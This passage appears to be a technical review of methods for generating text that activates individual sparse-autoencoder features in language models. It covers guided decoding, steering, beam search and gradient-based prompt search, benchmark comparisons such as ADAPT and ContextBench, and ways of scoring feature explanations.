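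Rare features make the classifier hard to train. Yang and Klein generated 10 million texts, and a set of that size would contain only about ten positive examples of a feature that fires on one text in a million. Their own training set contained almost no correct couplets, so they trained separate classifiers for meter, rhyme and sentence endings, each of which is common enough to learn. A single activation has no obvious parts to separate like this. Adding top-activating corpus examples to the training set would help, but it would also push the generated texts toward triggers the researcher already knows about.

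### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

FUDGE has no way of correcting a bad forecast. If the classifier wrongly gives an opening a low score, texts with that opening will be too rare in the output. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) address this in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Sequential Monte Carlo develops many texts in parallel and repeatedly copies the promising ones. The "twist" is a learned forecast of the kind described above. In its simplest form the method works like this:

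1. Add one token, sampled from the language model, to each of K unfinished texts.
2. Give each text a weight equal to its new forecast divided by its previous one.
3. Draw K texts from this group in proportion to their weights. The same text can be drawn more than once. Return to step 1.
4. At the last token, use the actual value of exp(βa(x)) in place of the new forecast.

With four texts and weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the first text has a 50% chance of filling each place in the next round, so it will have two copies on average. The texts with a weight of 1 each have a 59% chance of disappearing. Many versions redraw less often to avoid losing texts unnecessarily. The version in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) redraws only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, which happens when a few texts hold most of the weight. Four texts with 70%, 10%, 10% and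 10% of the weight have an effective sample size of about 1.9, the same as 1.9 equally weighted texts.

The last step uses the real activation, so the results approach the target distribution as K grows, even if the forecasts are poor, though poor forecasts require a larger K. Zhao and colleagues also describe a more efficient version that chooses each token in proportion to its probability times its forecast. This is essentially FUDGE's reweighting with a copying step to correct its errors. They report that twisted sequential Monte Carlo worked well for drawing out undesirable outputs, writing reviews with different sentiments and filling in missing text.

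A feature would supply a(x) in the final step and the training signal for the forecasts. The main obstacle would again be that the feature rarely activates. If the forecasts are uninformative and none of the texts has reached a trigger, all the weights are equal and the method does no better than best-of-n. If a single text then gets a high forecast, its copies may fill most of the places, and the final texts will share an opening. A researcher who wants varied examples would need several independent runs.

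The forecasts may also need more care for a feature than in other applications. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) used sequential Monte Carlo to guide agents that shop online, carry out simulated science experiments and craft items in a Minecraft-style game. The researchers trained their forecasts to predict the average future reward, which is simpler than predicting the average of its exponential, and found that this worked well. The simpler forecast could work badly for a feature. In the example of the two openings, it is 0.5 for the risky one and 2 for the steady one, which reverses the order given by the average of the exponential.

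Hwang and colleagues show that the method can guide a closed model, available only through a company's interface, because it needs only samples from that model. Similarly, a strong commercial model could write text one sentence at a time while the feature's own model, which would still have to be open, measured the activation.

### Steering as a generator

A researcher can also steer the model with the feature and see what it writes. Steering activates the feature directly, so the researcher then has to run the finished text through the model without steering to check whether the text itself activates the feature.

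This takes little compute because it needs no classifier or search, and the results can look convincing. *TopK Language Models* (2025) labeled individual neurons by the tokens that activated them most, then raised one neuron's activation by a fixed amount at every position. Raising the activation of a neuron labeled "work" produced noticeably more text about work. For these neurons, the tokens that activated them were closely related to the text they caused the model to write.

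That relationship often does not hold. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that detect patterns in the input from features that shape the output. They multiply each feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn hidden states into token predictions, then list the 20 tokens the feature promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much the probability of the listed tokens rises when they amplify the feature after a neutral opening.

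One feature in layer 8 of Google's Gemma 2 2B activates on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is close to zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it after "She saw a", the model wrote a sentence about a teacher at a medium setting and repeated the word "school" at a high setting. It was continuing as if the previous word had been "primary". This suggests a systematic problem with using steering to generate text that activates a feature. Amplifying a feature that detects a word may cause the model to write what usually follows that word, without writing the word itself. A researcher who looked only at the steered text might conclude that the feature detects schools.

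A feature in layer 22 shows the opposite pattern, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With the right amount of steering, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess. If the model read this text back, the feature might well activate, but probably on the words just before "hair", where the model is about to predict it. An input score of 0 means only that the tokens the feature fires on differ from the ones it promotes.

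Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero, and in between both scores were low. Steering with a late-layer feature is therefore most likely to produce text about what the feature promotes, and early-layer features are a poor choice. Even features with high scores on both measures can produce unexpected text. Amplifying one associated with "contact" produced the word "lenses".

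Choosing features by output score improved steering. On the AxBench benchmark, which combines ratings for concept, fluency and following instructions into a score from 0 to 2, the selected features scored 0.55 in layer 20 of the 9B model, up from the 0.19 that earlier work reported for dictionary features. Part of that gain comes from differences in the setup, since Arad and colleagues got 0.29 without selection. Asking the model to include the concept scored 1.08, so a prompt works better than steering when a researcher already knows what the text should be about.

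These scores don't show how often steered text activates the feature when it is run through the model again. AxBench rates whether the text contains the concept, and Arad and colleagues otherwise counted how many of the 20 promoted tokens appeared in it. The test in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) has a similar gap. The researchers sampled 300 features from each SAE and steered with those that had a valid explanation, using three prompts for each. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the text had moved toward the concept in the explanation. If the explanation is wrong, steered text could fail this test and still activate the feature, or pass without activating it. Measuring the activation would take one more run of the model per text.

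### Decoding with sparse features

Some recent work optimizes SAE activations during generation, but it targets whole patterns of features. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025), in *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, trained SAEs on the queries of a small model, Phi-3-mini. Queries are the internal numbers that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. They wanted the model to give feedback on students' code at a chosen level of Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of learning tasks from remembering to creating. For each level, they averaged the SAE activations over example texts. They then used gradients to move the activations of a new piece of feedback closer to the average for the desired level and further from the others, and converted the result back into queries. Setting the activations directly to the average made the outputs less varied.

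Their follow-up, *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026), added a test with answers that a program can check. Three models had to find short, safe or long routes through small mazes written as text. On safe routes, which avoid walls, the Qwen model succeeded 15.2% of the time with the method and 3.7% with examples in the prompt. The same optimization without an SAE reached 14.8%, so the sparse features added little. They helped more with feedback on code, where GPT-4o judged 25.4% of texts to be at the intended level out of six, compared with 21.1% without the SAE and about 17% expected from random guessing.

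The method doesn't carry over well to a single SAE feature. A sampler that can change the feature's activation directly can raise it without changing the words. This amounts to ordinary steering, and the text needs a second reading for the same reason. To find text that activates the feature, the sampler has to compute the score from the words alone, as best-of-n, FUDGE and sequential Monte Carlo do.

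There appear to be no published results for PPLM, FUDGE or twisted sequential Monte Carlo with the activation of a single neuron or dictionary feature as the score. The experiments that introduced these methods used attributes such as topic, sentiment and rhyme. The closest work uses other methods. Graham and colleagues test gradient-guided token search and prompting on single dictionary features. Cardoso and colleagues use beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring unfinished texts, and other researchers have tried steering and guided decoding with brain data.

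The case for applying the more elaborate samplers to features therefore rests on analogy with topics and couplets. That evidence suggests the samplers would be worth using mainly for features that rarely fire on ordinary text, but those are also the features for which it is hardest to train a forecast. For features that fire more often, best-of-n is a sensible place to start, and any comparison should give it as much computation as the other method.

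## Beam search over a model's own predictions: the ADAPT study

Beam search is a simple form of guided decoding that researchers have tested on single dictionary features. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022) describes the ordinary method as a search for the most probable text a language model could write. There are too many possible texts to check them all, so the search builds several at once, one token at a time, and repeatedly discards all but the most probable. To find text that activates a feature, one can rank the unfinished texts by activation instead of probability.

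### How the search works

Cardoso and colleagues tested a version called BEAST, which Sadasivan and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has two main settings, the number of texts to keep (k1) and the number of continuations to try for each (k2):

1. Start with k1 very short texts.
2. For each text, sample k2 possible next tokens from the language model's most probable predictions.
3. Run all k1 × k2 extended texts through the model and measure the feature's activation at the last token.
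4. Keep the k1 texts with the highest activations and return to step 2.

Suppose k1 is 2, k2 is 3, and the feature responds to magnets. The search has kept "The old" and "A strong". The model proposes "house", "man" and "compass" to follow the first, and "wind", "coffee" and "magnet" to follow the second. If "A strong magnet" has an activation of 6, "The old compass" has 2, and the other four texts are near zero, the search keeps the two with the highest activations. It drops "The old man" even if that text is far more probable than "The old compass", because probability affects only which tokens the model proposes.

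Cardoso and colleagues ran BEAST with 128 texts and 32 continuations of each, which makes 4,096 candidates per step, or about 41,000 for a ten-token prompt. The search is still fast because it needs no gradients and runs the model only once on each candidate, which gives both the candidate's activation and the predictions for the next step.

Beam search resembles sequential Monte Carlo, but it keeps the highest-scoring texts instead of sampling them in proportion to their weights, so the texts it keeps are not a fair sample of those that activate the feature. Beam search also uses the current activation where sequential Monte Carlo uses a forecast, so it may discard "hit the" before "nail" can activate the idiom feature.

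### Inserting tokens in the middle

Cardoso and colleagues found that adding tokens only at the end works poorly when the score is the activation at the last token. They give the hypothetical example of a feature that fires only on the token "foo". Once a text ends in "foo", adding any other token lowers the score because the feature does not fire on it, so the search keeps adding "foo" and ends up with "foo foo foo".

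Using the maximum over all tokens would remove the pressure to repeat, but adding tokens at the end still couldn't raise the activation on an earlier "foo", even if different words before it would make the feature fire more strongly.

Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, therefore also inserts tokens at random positions in the middle of the text, sampling them from the model's predictions at that point. Those predictions depend only on the words to the left, so an inserted token may not fit the words that follow. ADAPT also divides the search into three groups that don't compete with each other, which stops minor variations of one text from filling the whole beam.

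The best texts from this first stage become the starting prompts for a second stage of 25 rounds. In each round, ADAPT tries replacing single tokens. It is equally likely to choose the replacements using gradients, as GCG does, or to sample them from the model's predictions. A fluency penalty starts near zero and rises in later rounds, so the early search is almost unconstrained.

### Results on 486 features

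Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with BEAST, GCG and EPO on 486 dictionary features, 81 from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They chose features that varied in how often they fire, how many different tokens they fire on, and whether they fire on one token or across a whole passage. Most prompts were ten tokens long, though EPO could vary the length between 8 and 15. A run took about 80 seconds on one GPU under good conditions, so a dictionary of 16,000 features would take about 15 days.

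The ADAPT study scored each prompt against the top-activating corpus examples using two measures, neither of which accounts for fluency. The activation ratio is the prompt's activation divided by that of the best corpus example, so a prompt that reaches 12 when the best example reaches 10 has a ratio of 1.2. The activation rank is the prompt's place among the top 15 examples after removing duplicates, from 1 if it beats them all to 16 if it beats none.

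The table compares the methods in pairs, with the more successful one first:

| More successful method | Other method | Features on which the first reached a higher activation |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG | BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST | EPO | 50.2% |

ADAPT's lead over the other methods is large, but EPO's result probably understates what it can do. By design, EPO devotes part of its search to fluent prompts with weaker activations, which don't count in this comparison. It also tried at most 9,600 candidates per run (50 rounds, six prompts and 32 candidates for each prompt), an eighth of the 76,800 that Thompson and colleagues used. GCG had the same limit, but Cardoso and colleagues used it to improve six prompts independently and counted only the best one.

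Beam search and gradient-based search tended to fail on different features. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. ADAPT matched or beat both in every layer, and GCG very rarely succeeded on a feature where ADAPT failed. Perhaps GCG did better in early layers because features there often depend on a few specific tokens, which gradients can pick out from the whole vocabulary but which may never appear among the model's likely continuations. Features in later layers may depend more on context, which is easier to build up from plausible text.

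A second experiment suggests why the two kinds of search work well together. For 50 features, Cardoso and colleagues took prompts from the earlier GCG runs and tried two sets of single-token changes, one chosen with gradients and the other sampled from the model's predictions. Among the gradient-chosen tokens, those with the best gradient estimates were only slightly more likely to raise the activation than the rest, but they produced a disproportionate share of the largest gains. Many of the sampled tokens that raised the activation had poor gradient estimates, so GCG would probably have missed them. The ones with the worst estimates were mostly punctuation and formatting.

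### Do fluency penalties help?

Cardoso and colleagues found no evidence that a fluency penalty helps when visualizing a feature, either by keeping the search from getting stuck in gibberish that activates the feature only weakly or by making the final prompt easier for people to understand.

To test the first, they added a cross-entropy penalty to GCG and ran it on 50 features from the last three of the six layers, favoring those on which GCG had struggled. They tried penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher weights lowered activation across the whole set. Such a penalty usually reduces activation somewhat, and any gain from steering the search away from dead ends was too small to make up for this. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a similar result for the task of finding prompts that have the same effect on a model as a given original. A fluency penalty made those prompts more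 fluent but less similar in effect to the original.

For the second test, three raters, including one of the study's authors, judged prompts for 60 features: the same 50 plus ten for which the search had beaten the best corpus example. For each feature, the raters saw an explanation, some top-activating corpus examples, and three prompts in random order, one each from GCG, GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and ADAPT. They gave a prompt a 1 if they saw no pattern, a 3 if they could understand the pattern only with the help of the explanation and examples, and a 5 if the pattern was obvious and matched the examples. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

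The ratings for GCG were nearly the same with and without the penalty. Activation mattered more. For GCG without a penalty, activation and rating correlated at 0.645, and the prompts that beat the best corpus example were overwhelmingly interpretable even though nothing in the search favored readable text. Adding ten high-activation features probably raised the correlation somewhat by widening the range of activations. ADAPT's prompts got clearly higher ratings than those from either version of GCG, but the test doesn't show whether this came from their higher activations, their model-written starting text or ADAPT's late fluency penalty.

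This is good evidence that a prompt can be gibberish and still show what a feature responds to. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) help explain how in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They studied ten-token prompts that a variant of GCG had found for making a model write a particular continuation. They could shorten 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens, without changing the continuation. Many of the remaining tokens were fillers that they could replace with unrelated ones. The most important tokens were often related in meaning to the continuation, and people could pick them out fairly well. The tokens that the researchers marked as important had a median of 2 possible substitutes, compared with 15 for the others.

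A reader may likewise be able to ignore the fillers and notice a feature's trigger. Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT to activate two features at once, one for Marvel films and one for magnets. The prompt it found was mostly garbled but contained the words "Stark magnet". Tony Stark is a Marvel character, so both triggers are easy to see. Deleting every token that barely affects the activation might help a reader more than a fluency penalty would.

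The result may not carry over to neurons. Thompson and colleagues could make little sense of the strongest prompts for some of the neurons they studied, perhaps because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A good dictionary feature has a narrower trigger, which is easier to spot among meaningless tokens.

Fluency may matter even for dictionary features. The raters had the explanation and corpus examples in front of them, so they were checking whether a prompt matched a known pattern. Discovering an unknown pattern from a generated prompt is harder, and readable text might help more with that task. The rating scale also gave a lower score to a prompt that showed the pattern in a new form, such as another language, although new forms are one of the main things that generation can add to a corpus search.

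The penalty in the rating test may also have been too weak to change much. Features in later layers tend to have much higher activations, and the penalty was not adjusted for this. If a feature can reach 80, for example, lowering a prompt's cross-entropy from 12 to 4 at a weight of 1 is worth 8 points, only a tenth of that activation. The rating test did not include the higher weights that clearly reduced activation, so it is unclear whether those weights would have made the prompts easier to understand.

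### The language model as a source of text

A language-model prior can also help by supplying the search's starting text. In the main comparison, GCG reached its highest average activation when it started from a prompt written by a language model, and its lowest when it started from a string of random tokens. Cardoso and colleagues then ran GCG three times from each prompt on the 50 harder features. The model-written start did better in 62% of configurations.

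This is weaker evidence than it appears. It compares one prompt of each kind, and the researchers picked them because they had done best and worst in earlier runs that included the same features. If each feature counts as one configuration, 62% is 31 out of 50, and two equally good prompts would produce a result at least that favorable to the model-written one about 6% of the time. Chance also made runs from the same start differ in final activation, typically by 20% of the best corpus example's activation, so trying several starts seems at least as important as choosing a good one.

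Studies of related tasks agree that starting from natural text makes the result more readable, but not on whether it makes the search more successful. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used EPO to find prompts that move a model's internal state away from unwanted traits, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. Random starts tended to produce fragments. Starting from "Let's think critically and disagree if necessary" produced "think twice and ask if necessary. Yet", which lowered the rate of unwanted answers from 69% to 56%. They report that starting from natural text made the prompts only slightly less effective, though their most effective prompts were often incoherent.

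Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, tried to recover a question from its answer, such as a question about tennis from "Roger Federer". Starting GCG from a model-written question made its results more fluent but no better at eliciting the answer. GCG with a fluency penalty still produced gibberish when it started from random tokens. When it started from a model-written question, it produced much more natural questions, but they were less effective at eliciting the answer.

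Their own method uses the same objective as the penalized search, the log-probability of the answer given the question plus the log-probability of the question, but it samples instead of maximizing. It starts from a model-written question and repeatedly proposes a small edit, drawing new tokens from a language model's predictions. It accepts or rejects each edit at random, with probabilities set so that, over many steps, questions appear in proportion to how well they satisfy the objective. The resulting questions were the most fluent of any method and only slightly worse than the real ones at producing the answer. Penalized GCG with a model-written start came close, so much of the benefit seems to come from the starting text.

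The same sampler could target a feature if β times the activation replaced the answer's log-probability, which gives the target distribution for guided decoding. Fluency penalties may do poorly in GCG simply because it changes one token at a time, and many of the steps between gibberish and natural text score worse than the starting point. Their poor results therefore don't show that a language-model prior is useless. Starting with natural text and drawing changes from a language model is probably better than starting with random tokens and penalizing unnatural text.

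### Readable text and natural activations

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent text reveals more about a model's mechanisms and is more like the text it will process in use. When they counted only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, EPO beat GCG on most features, whereas GCG ranked above EPO in the ADAPT study. Which method is better therefore depends heavily on whether unnatural text counts.

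There is some evidence that models process such text differently from natural text. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found that machine-generated prompts activate different units from natural ones, even when they lead to similar output. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, distinguished the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy using a small number of internal activations. A feature might therefore fire on gibberish for reasons that rarely apply to ordinary text, even if the trigger seems obvious to a reader.

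It isn't clear how much these differences matter. Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activations to zero and found that, in most layers, the output changed about as much for natural prompts as for optimized ones. For a single feature, a researcher can check directly by putting the suspected trigger into several ordinary sentences and measuring the activation again.

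## Prompted writing against corpus examples and gradient search: ContextBench

ContextBench compares corpus search, prompted writing and gradient-guided token search as sources of text that activates the same dictionary features. Graham and colleagues counted only text whose cross-entropy fell within a set range, which the ADAPT study did not do. Prompted writing came last by a wide margin, partly for reasons that have little to do with how well a language model can write text that activates a feature.

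### The features and the writer's prompt

Graham and colleagues chose 205 dictionary features by hand from public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used layers 14 and above and left out features that fire on more than 2% of tokens or fewer than 0.001%. They then sorted the features by three properties that might affect how hard it is to find activating text:

| Property | Low | Medium | High |
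|---|---|---|---|
| Density (share of tokens that activate the feature) | Under 0.1% | 0.1% to 0.5% | Over 0.5% |
| Vocabulary diversity | One word, such as "off" | A family of words, such as expletives | Many words, such as any German text |
| Spread across a passage | One token, such as a question mark | A phrase, such as a description of a profession | The whole passage, such as fiction |

Each of the 27 combinations of these levels contains at least two features. This makes the set more varied than a random sample, so success rates on it may not match those for a whole dictionary.

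GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote the prompted passages. Its prompt contained an automatically generated description of the feature and the top-activating corpus examples, ranked by activation, both from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs dictionary features. The instructions were to look for themes, jargon and style that the strongest examples shared, note its reasoning, and write fluent passages of one or two sentences that reused the recurring concepts. GPT-4o received no feedback on how strongly its passages activated the feature, so it couldn't correct a wrong guess.

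The gradient-based searches, by contrast, were given no description or examples. They started from random web text and measured the activation at every step. EPO ran three times per feature, for 150 iterations each, on 36-token prompts.

### Two hybrids of search and writing

EPO changes single tokens, so it can get stuck when a better prompt requires several changes at once. Graham and colleagues tried two ways of making larger changes with the help of a language model. The first, EPO-Assist, uses GPT-4o:

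1. Run EPO for 50 iterations.
2. Show GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation.
3. Ask it for new sentences in natural language. Some should be grammatical paraphrases of the strongest prompts, at least one should closely follow the best, and others should try different guesses about the trigger.
4. Trim or pad the sentences to the right length, add them to the search, and continue.

GPT-4o has better information here than when it writes alone, because the ranked prompts show which wordings have worked.

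The second hybrid, EPO-Inpainting, uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model. LLaDA learned to write by filling in randomly masked tokens, and it can use the words on both sides of a gap. The method calls it every 15 iterations:

1. Measure how much each token in a prompt contributes to the activation.
2. Freeze the tokens that contribute most, plus some random ones to preserve the sentence's structure.
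3. Mask the rest and have LLaDA fill them in.
4. Return the new prompt to the gradient search.

Suppose the search for a magnet feature has reached "Attrib strong magnet )) pulled st nail". If the method freezes "magnet", "pulled" and "nail", LLaDA might return "The old magnet slowly pulled the nail".

A feature may fire on one token because of earlier tokens. The idiom feature, for example, fires on "nail" only because "hit the" comes before it, so the activation may disappear if LLaDA replaces "hit the". Freezing random tokens will sometimes prevent this, and EPO can discard a prompt whose activation has dropped.

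The additions take little time. An EPO iteration on Gemma took about a second on one GPU, and all three runs for a feature took roughly eight minutes. A call to LLaDA took about half a second, and a call to GPT-4o took about seven seconds.

### Win rates

For each feature, Graham and colleagues took the text from each source that activated the feature most strongly, considering only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Corpus examples produced stronger activation than GPT-4o's text on 81.3% of features, and EPO-Inpainting's text produced stronger activation than corpus examples on 96.9%.

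An earlier version of the paper has fuller results for the 102 Gemma features. In the last column, 1 is meant to be the feature's highest recorded activation on corpus text:

| Source | Beats corpus examples | Beats GPT-4o | Features with text in range | Median of best activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.1% | 98.0% | 101 | 2.72 |
| EPO-Assist | 94.1% | 99.0% | 101 | 2.81 |
| EPO | 95.1% | 97.1% | 101 | 2.40 |
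| GCG | 54.9% | 70.7% | 80 | 1.44 |
| Corpus examples | – | 85.9% | 99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | – | 75 | 0.77 |

EPO alone beat the corpus examples on 95.1% of features, so nearly all of the hybrids' lead over the corpus comes from the gradient search. EPO-Inpainting beat EPO alone on 61 of the 102 features, and EPO-Assist did so on 58. If two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as EPO-Assist's would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

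GPT-4o's win and loss rates of 13.1% and 85.9% seem to include forfeits, which are losses on features where it had no text in range. The rates correspond to 13 wins and 85 losses across 99 features, but GPT-4o had text in range for only 75. Without the 24 apparent forfeits, it lost on 61 of 75 features, or 81.3%, which matches the main figure. That figure therefore probably leaves out forfeits, and it may rest on 75 Gemma features rather than the full set of 205.

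EPO and its hybrids gained most on features that fire on many different words. The activations they reached rose with vocabulary diversity, while those reached by GPT-4o and the corpus examples stayed low. A small corpus sample may already contain "off" in most of its usual contexts but only a fraction of the text that could activate a broader feature, which would explain the difference.

### Recent celebrities and the number "1"

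Graham and colleagues illustrate the differences with two features. The top corpus examples for the first suggest that it fires mainly on recent celebrities, but EPO and its hybrids produced text about famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. The corpus sample may have contained more text about recent celebrities, in which case "famous people" would be a better explanation of the feature.

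GPT-4o was unlikely to discover this because it was instructed to reuse the main concepts from the strongest examples, and writing about a nineteenth-century composer would have meant departing from them. Sentences about current film stars could activate the feature well even if the explanation remained too narrow.

Neuronpedia's description of the second feature misled GPT-4o. The feature fires mostly on the number "1". If the description had been "numerical data in business reports" (an invented example), GPT-4o might have written "Sales rose by 47% in 2023", which fits the description but contains no 1. Further attempts from the same description would probably repeat the mistake. The gradient search did not use a description, and it found text with the right trigger.

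If sentences that fit a feature's description don't activate the feature, the description is probably wrong, and some researchers score explanations this way. GPT-4o's failure is therefore useful evidence, but its prompt also included corpus examples, so the low activations could be due to the description, the examples or how GPT-4o interpreted them.

Successful searches also need follow-up tests. Strong activations on past celebrities don't show whether the feature responds to fame or to the way people write about historical figures. A researcher could keep a sentence fixed and change only the name, from a film star of the 1930s to a current one and then to an invented person. For the other feature, the researcher could compare "1", "2", "11" and "one". A language model can easily write these variations once the search results suggest what to vary.

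*Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* describes a similar case from 2024, when EPO was applied to dictionary features. The researchers had labeled one feature in an earlier Gemma model "something is prohibited", but the generated prompts focused more on meetings. They concluded that their label seemed to be wrong. That may be premature, and testing the feature on ordinary sentences about bans and about meetings would be a better way to decide.

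### Corpus size and number of attempts

The corpus examples came from a fairly small search. Neuronpedia's page for a Gemma feature lists 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens from the Pile. For a Llama feature, it lists 24,576 passages of the same length, or about 3.1 million tokens from SlimPajama. Paulo and colleagues searched about twice as much text as the Gemma sample, and Thompson and colleagues searched about a hundred times as much for one of their neurons. A feature at ContextBench's lower density limit would fire on only about 47 tokens in the Gemma sample.

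A larger search would find stronger examples, but it might not close the gap with EPO-Inpainting, whose median was 2.7 times the recorded maximum. For example, if the best activation in 4.7 million tokens were 10, and activations became ten times rarer with every 2 units of strength, searching a hundred times as much text would raise the expected maximum to about 14, or 1.4 times the original. Real features may have longer or shorter tails than this, so only a larger search would settle the question.

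GPT-4o wrote only six texts for each of the 102 Gemma features, 612 in total, while EPO ran for 450 iterations and tried several changes in each. If each GPT-4o text has a 5% chance of beating the best corpus example, six independent attempts have a 26% chance of beating it at least once, and 100 attempts have a 99% chance. More attempts would help less with a feature like the one for "1", because the misleading description affects every attempt. GPT-4o would need feedback on how strongly its texts activate the feature so that it could revise its guess.

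The comparison also measures GPT-4o's texts against the most extreme examples in its own prompt. An imitation of an unusually strong example will tend to be weaker than the original, even if the writer has understood the feature. Across all the texts, inside or outside the cross-entropy range, the median activation was 0.55 for GPT-4o's texts and 0.61 for the top corpus examples, of which there were about ten per feature. A typical GPT-4o text therefore activated the feature almost as strongly as a typical top example, and much of the corpus's lead comes from its best examples.

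Another ContextBench task suggests that GPT-4o's main handicap was a lack of information. Each method had to rewrite one sentence in a short story so that a model would predict a different word at the end. On 66 stories, GPT-4o beat EPO 72.7% of the time and a human writer 92.4% of the time. GPT-4o had the target word and could work out what kind of sentence would produce it, whereas the writer has to infer the target from imperfect evidence when it is a dictionary feature.

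On the same task, gradient search can exploit meanings a writer would not consider. In one story, the aim was to make "rash" more likely than "sound" as a description of a politician's healthcare plan. EPO produced a garbled sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which raised the probability of "rash" through its medical meaning. When the target is a feature, such a shortcut could reveal a real trigger or waste a researcher's time, so Graham and colleagues inspect the results by hand.

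### Maximum activation and testing explanations

ContextBench scores only the strongest text, which works well for visualization but poorly for testing an explanation. Suppose one writer produces ten sentences that all reach 0.6, and another produces nine that don't activate the feature and one that reaches 1.2. The second writer scores higher, even though the first writer's sentences are much better evidence that the explanation is right. For testing explanations, GPT-4o's median of 0.55 looks like a success on many features, provided weaker activations still reflect the same concept.

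ContextBench also asks for no near misses, so its win rates can't show which source of text is best for checking explanations.

Even for visualization, the ranking depends on how researchers summarize activation across a passage. Graham and colleagues repeated the comparison using average activation over all tokens as both the search target and the score. EPO-Inpainting then only tied with corpus examples, at 50%, while GCG beat them on 75.2% of features. Text scores higher on this measure when it activates the feature on many tokens, and the natural words that LLaDA fills in may lower the average. Graham and colleagues prefer the maximum, partly because Neuronpedia uses it to select examples. Corpus examples beat GPT-4o under both measures, including on 73.7% of features under the average.

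Some of the underlying activations look unreliable. Scores are scaled so that the highest corpus activation should be 1, but one corpus example scored 35, which should be impossible if its activation and the maximum were calculated the same way. The 2024 work on EPO had a related problem, as its activations were not comparable with Neuronpedia's because they left out the SAE's offset and scaling. Whatever caused the mismatch in ContextBench, it should affect win rates less than average scores, since each comparison is between texts for the same feature.

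### How far cross-entropy measures fluency

The correlation of 0.94 between human fluency ratings and negative cross-entropy is based on 80 rewritten story sentences, 20 each from EPO, its two hybrids and GPT-4o. Five people rated the sentences from 0 (incoherent) to 5 (perfectly natural), and they agreed closely.

The correlation is good evidence that cross-entropy can separate garbled text from natural prose. It is weaker evidence about the feature task, where the text doesn't have to fit into a story. The sample also ranged from incoherent EPO output to polished GPT-4o sentences, and such a wide range can produce a high correlation even if cross-entropy is poor at ranking texts of similar quality.

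The upper limit of 9 is generous. At that limit, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is about 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 400 at the limit of 6 that Thompson and colleagues used. With their stricter limit and a larger corpus, their optimized prompts did slightly worse than corpus passages. Although they targeted random directions in a different model, EPO-Inpainting's 96.9% win rate could also be much lower with a limit of 6 and a larger corpus.

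The lower cross-entropy limit of 3 may have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage. Gemma 2 2B has an average cross-entropy of 2.94 on the evaluation text used in Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page about one of the model's SAEs. Short passages usually have higher values because the model has less context, but a fluent, predictable sentence could easily fall below 3. Only 261 of GPT-4o's 612 texts were in range, and most of the others were probably too predictable rather than too garbled. The limit is meant to exclude repetitive text, but checking directly for repeated words would do that without excluding ordinary sentences.

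The range can change which language model seems to be the better assistant. Graham and colleagues tried EPO-Assist with the smaller GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini's sentences had an average cross-entropy of 5.38, compared with 8.46 for GPT-4o's, which stayed closer to EPO's garbled prompts. GPT-4o was slightly more effective across all outputs, but GPT-4o-mini won 60% of the comparisons within the range because more of its text fell within it. They also plot activation against cross-entropy for individual features, so readers can see how the ranking changes with a different limit.

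## Scoring an explanation by the text written from it

In ContextBench, GPT-4o worked from both a description of the feature and its top corpus examples, so it is hard to tell which one caused a weak result. If the writer sees only the explanation, the texts it produces test that explanation, because a good explanation should let a writer who knows nothing else about the feature produce text that activates it.

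### The test and its scores

The test has the same outline in most studies:

1. Give a language model, the writer, the explanation and nothing else about the feature.
2. Have it write several texts that fit the explanation.
3. Collect neutral texts that don't fit it, either from the same writer or at random from a corpus.
4. Run all the texts through the model that contains the feature and compare the activations.

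Let a₁ to aₙ be the activations on the n matching texts, and b₁ to bₘ those on the m neutral ones. The simplest score is the mean difference:

D = (mean of a − mean of b) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the feature's activation on corpus text, which makes scores comparable between features with different scales.

Another score takes every possible pair of one matching and one neutral text and counts how often the matching text has the higher activation:

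W = (pairs with aᵢ > bⱼ + half the tied pairs) / (n × m)

W is 1 if every matching text beats every neutral one, and about 0.5 if the explanation has nothing to do with the feature. Puri and colleagues rescale W to get the score they call clarity, which is the absolute value of a Gini coefficient:

clarity = |2W − 1|

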